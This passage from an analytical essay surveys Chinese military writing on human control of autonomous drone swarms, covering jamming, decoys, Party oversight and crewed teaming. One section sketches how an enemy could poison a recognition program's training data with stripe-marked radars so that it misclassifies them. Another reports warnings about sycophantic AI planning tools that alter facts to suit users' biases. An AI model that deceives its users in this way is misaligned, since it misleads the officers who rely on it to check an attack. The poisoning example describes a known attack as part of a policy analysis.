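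Much of that increase came from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share in which writers insisted on the commander's authority rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim also searched for phrases and did not read each argument closely, so an article predicting the end of "human-in-the-loop" control could have been counted by mistake. But *PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, and Lim reasonably treats eight years of repetition as a commitment by the institution, whatever individual officers think. That repetition is better evidence of the PLA's public position than any single essay on swarms.

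These articles are clearer about who makes the decision to attack than about when it is made. In Lim's account, commanders delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene, which they can't exercise when the link is broken.

Li Xu (2019), one of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey, argues for human control more strongly than most. Li calls total autonomy for machines "a disaster for the whole human race" and wants commanders at every level to make decisions and issue combat orders personally. But Li accepts that autonomous systems might one day need no human control, as long as people decide when and how to use them. An officer who ordered a swarm to search a ten-kilometre box for forty minutes would arguably meet that condition.

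Li Jiyong leaves less room for pre-mission authorization. In a *PLA Daily* essay of 7 May 2020 on the infantry of the future, Li wants people to control machines, with a permanent link between the fighting at the front and the operators in the rear, but doesn't explain how the link would survive jamming.

### Fragile algorithms and poisoned data

On the same page of the newspaper, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warn that the algorithms may not be good enough. War changes quickly, and different sides' AI systems may interact on the battlefield in ways that cause accidents. Armies also routinely try to break into each other's systems, and algorithms that learn from large amounts of data are fragile when some of the data are "poisonous".

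An enemy could poison a recognition program's training data by slipping altered pictures into it. Suppose 200 of the pictures show radars with a white stripe, and the enemy has labelled them as lorries. The program may learn that a stripe means "lorry" and still pass every test that uses unmarked radars. In war, the enemy could then paint stripes on its radars so that the swarm ignores them, though a person would still recognise them as radars.

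Xu and Yang also fear that human supervision could weaken or disappear at every level, from tactics to strategy. They imagine a fully automated war in which AI picks out targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as fighting starts. Each side would have so little time to respond that it would be tempted to strike first. They also see the low cost of swarms as a danger, because cheap attacks with few casualties make it easier to start a war. Other PLA authors consider that low cost one of the main attractions of swarms.

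They nevertheless expect armies to press ahead. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be safer if both held back, but neither dares to fall behind. They ask readers to manage the risks but propose no rule on human approval.

A third essay on the page, by Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang, is about wargames and combat simulations. They argue that simulations help people understand a military problem but are poor at predicting its outcome. Even with accurate data and a sound model, the possible results vary so widely by chance that the average of many runs may be far from what happens. They want people to intervene more in simulations, since a program can follow only the framework its designers gave it. A commander who approves a swarm mainly because it did well in simulation is relying on the kind of prediction they distrust.

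Advocates of autonomy can reply that people fail too, often by being slow. Iida, in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, attributes this argument to a 2019 *PLA Daily* article by Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Science. Yuan and colleagues would give AI command authority in tactical actions such as air defence, missile defence and network defence, but a human would command directly if the action was politically sensitive, had a special objective or took place in complex surroundings. People would also keep strategic decisions, such as when to start and end the fighting.

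Yuan and colleagues' examples are all defensive. A missile flying at 1,000 metres per second covers 30 km in 30 seconds, and few civilian objects in the sky behave like it. A swarm looking for radars around a Taiwanese port would have more time but could make many more kinds of mistake. The attack would also be politically sensitive and take place in complex surroundings, so by their criteria a human should probably command it.

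More recent writing suggests that the technical worries have lasted. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. They found PLA authors concerned about scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has little combat data of its own to train a recognition program. Advocates could answer by limiting a swarm to easily recognised targets, such as transmitting radars, though a crew can switch its radar off.

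Sycophantic AI could also weaken the human's part in the decision. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 *PLA Daily* called AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases a "severe threat". A drone's recognition program doesn't interact with a user, but the software that helps an officer plan the mission does. If the officer expects five radars in the target area, a sycophantic planning tool may confirm that number even if it is wrong, and the officer's approval will then be a poor check on the attack.

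### An enemy who learns the swarm's rules

Wu Minwen, a Chinese military commentator, has warned that an enemy could decipher a swarm's algorithms by examining a drone that had crashed intact or by watching how the swarm reacts. If the drones always attacked the strongest radar signal, for example, one decoy transmitting a strong signal from an empty field could attract a whole swarm of 20. An operator watching video would probably notice the mistake after the first few drones attacked.

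Designers can make the swarm harder to predict. If each of the 20 drones chose at random among five real radars and the decoy, on average only three or four would attack the decoy, even if the enemy knew the rule. But the commander wouldn't know the drones' targets beforehand either, which would make it harder to approve the attack in any detail.

*Secure communication technologies for UAV swarm*, a Chinese survey, finds threats at almost every point where drones cooperate, communicate, prove their identity or recognise each other, because a swarm has to work in an open electromagnetic environment. The survey focuses on technical protection and does not treat human control as the remedy. Advocates of autonomy have a good reply here too, since attackers can use the operator link to send forged orders. A drone that accepts no orders after launch avoids that risk, but its operators can't tell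 it to stop.

Chinese authors have drawn different lessons from the drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria. Zhang and Wang used it to show the weakness of a swarm that depends on a ground station. Dong Jianmin (2019), cited by Pollpeter and Kerrigan, took the Russians' capture of six of the 13 drones as an early example of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain". If Dong is right, a swarm with more of its "brain" on board gives the enemy more to attack. It is unclear which of the drones' links the Russians attacked, so the incident is not conclusive evidence for either view.

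### Too many machines to direct

Some Chinese writers also warn that directing many uncrewed systems at once may cause chaos, partly because of the workload. But the workload can also be an argument for autonomy. Zhao and Lü want more automation because commanders are overloaded.

Systems may also get in each other's way, which is closer to Xu and Yang's concern about accidents. A force with five kinds of autonomous system has ten pairs to test together, and one with 20 kinds has 190, not counting encounters among three systems at once. The problem is worse when a swarm has lost contact with its operator, because nobody can tell it that a friendly helicopter has entered its area.

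Advocates could propose keeping everyone else out of the area for the length of the mission. This works for a remote air-defence site. During a landing, however, several services need the same few kilometres of coast and the timetable is likely to slip, so the commander would have to delay the troops or accept a risk to them from their own drones.

### Party control and delegated authority

Chinese authors seldom cite the Communist Party's demand for control over the armed forces as a reason for the PLA to reject swarms that act alone, though it seems an obvious one. Lim found that the arguments for human authority in *PLA Daily* are professional ones, about a commander's judgement and responsibility rather than the Party's power. Analysts who attribute the PLA's caution about autonomous weapons to Party control are mostly making their own inference.

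A recent debate about human commanders gives the inference some support. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws on the *South China Morning Post*, describes at least four *PLA Daily* articles since 30 July 2026 on giving frontline commanders more freedom. The first calls mission command the "basic mode of distributed operations" and argues that dispersed units without real-time orders must decide for themselves while following their superior's intent. This is nearly the same as the lost-link argument for autonomous drones, but it concerns soldiers.

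On 18 October, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin complained in the same newspaper that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to ask permission "level by level". They want a frontline unit's authority to widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. A unit that already holds authority can also keep fighting if the enemy destroys its headquarters. But they say strategic and campaign-level operations must stay under centralized command.

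The article of 2 November comes even closer to pre-mission authorization. Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu, of the Air Force Research Institute, describe how Ukrainian units use Delta, a system for sharing battlefield information. A unit can strike without asking again if it already has the authority and the target is inside its assigned area. An order to a swarm could take the same form. However, Xu and Feng were describing a foreign army, whose soldiers can question an order that no longer makes sense.

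DroneXL adds that a Party committee oversees major decisions inside a PLA unit, and that the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar. If the PLA hesitates to let its officers act without permission, it may well hesitate to let machines do so. But it might also accept them, because a Party committee could approve a swarm's targets, area and time limit before launch, and the drones would have no political views and no discretion beyond their software. That approval could give senior leaders more control over an attack than they have when a junior officer chooses the targets.

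Xi's purges make this more plausible. By January 2026, five of the six members he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. Lim argues that the purges show distrust of human commanders, and that the turn to AI is based on a hope that machines will compensate for them. This motive is Lim's interpretation, but it is a good reason not to assume that a leader who wants control must dislike autonomy.

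The stronger political objection is that nobody can call the swarm back. A leadership that agreed to a ceasefire would not want its drones to go on attacking for another 28 minutes, even if a Party committee had approved every detail. China's official position at the United Nations favours banning a narrow class of lethal autonomous weapons, and one of the criteria for that class is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Pollpeter and Kerrigan described this position in 2021 as support for only limited arms control.

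### A crewed aircraft near the swarm

Manned-unmanned teaming can keep a person involved without relying on a distant ground station. The crew of a nearby aircraft lets the drones do the routine flying and "commands by intervention", stepping in for important decisions. This fits what many Chinese writers want, and the broader theme of human-machine teaming appeared in 34 of the 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed.

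Shortening the link can greatly reduce the jammer's advantage. In the earlier example, a jammer 5 km from the drone produced a signal 30 dB stronger than commands from an operator 50 km away. If a crew used the same 10-watt transmitter 10 km from the drone, the difference would fall to 16 dB, and 20 dB of protection from coding would keep the link working.

With that protection, the crew could be at most about 16 km from the drone. If the aircraft was directly behind the drone, the crew would be about 21 km from the jammer, and probably about as close to the air defences it was helping to protect. Many surface-to-air missiles have a much longer range. A 100-watt transmitter would let the crew stay 50 km back, but its stronger signal would be easier to detect. The crew could instead wait at 50 km with the weaker transmitter and fly closer when it lost contact. At 250 metres per second, closing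 to 16 km would take a little over two minutes.

Advocates of full autonomy can fairly object that this gives up one of the swarm's main advantages, that the attacker doesn't have to risk anyone's life. Also, if the enemy shoots down or jams the aircraft, the choice is the same as before.

The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute judges that the Chinese air force has probably made significant progress on teaming, and that combat units began helping to test the methods as early as 2024. This suggests that the air force sees a continuing role for crews, though it could easily develop more independent swarms at the same time.

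### Why outside analysts disagree

Outside analysts disagree widely about how much human control the PLA intends to keep, partly because they read different kinds of text.

| Analysis | Texts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021 | 52 press articles, 2017 to 2020 | Most writers keep humans in command, with limited control over machines at the tactical level |
| Chen and Stewart, 2025 | Papers on swarms | Authors stress autonomy only for non-lethal functions |
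| Wang and colleagues at RAND, 2026 | Over 100 articles, mostly from journals, 2024 to 2025 | The PLA wants AI to speed up attacks and make them more autonomous |
| Lim, 2026 | *PLA Daily*, 2018 to 2026 | Writers affirm the commander's final authority more and more often |
| *The Diplomat*, as CSET summarises it | Research on swarms for urban warfare with links to the PLA | The PLA seeks strikes with minimal human oversight |

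The 2021 study is now an early view of the subject. About 69 per cent of its articles came from *PLA Daily*, so it overlaps with Lim's much larger collection, and the two largely agree. Both describe what writers tell military readers about command. Chen and Stewart instead examined what swarm researchers say their systems do, not who may permit an attack.

Wang and colleagues at RAND focused on the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it. They found that some senior officers wanted more of those steps to be autonomous. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote of intelligent combat systems that make "instant kills" possible. This supports the analysts who see growing confidence in tactical autonomy. But a faster kill chain can still include a human decision. Wang and colleagues also caution that academic articles may not reflect what PLA units do.

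They also found little discussion of escalation or of AI acting beyond human control. Xu and Yang had warned about both in 2020, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found several writers who expected AI to encourage first strikes. PLA authors may have become less worried since then, or less willing to publish their worries. But the later study drew heavily on academic journals and the earlier one on newspapers, so the difference may be only because engineers and essayists write about different topics.

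The sharpest disagreement, with Chen and Stewart on one side and the article that CSET summarises on the other, is harder to explain this way because both deal with research on swarms. They may differ on what counts as human control. In a 2019 article by Wei Dong and Kai Gao, included in the Pollpeter and Kerrigan survey, people choose the targets and assign the missions, and the weapons then carry out the reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment by themselves. Analysts could accurately describe this as either human command or a strike with minimal oversight.
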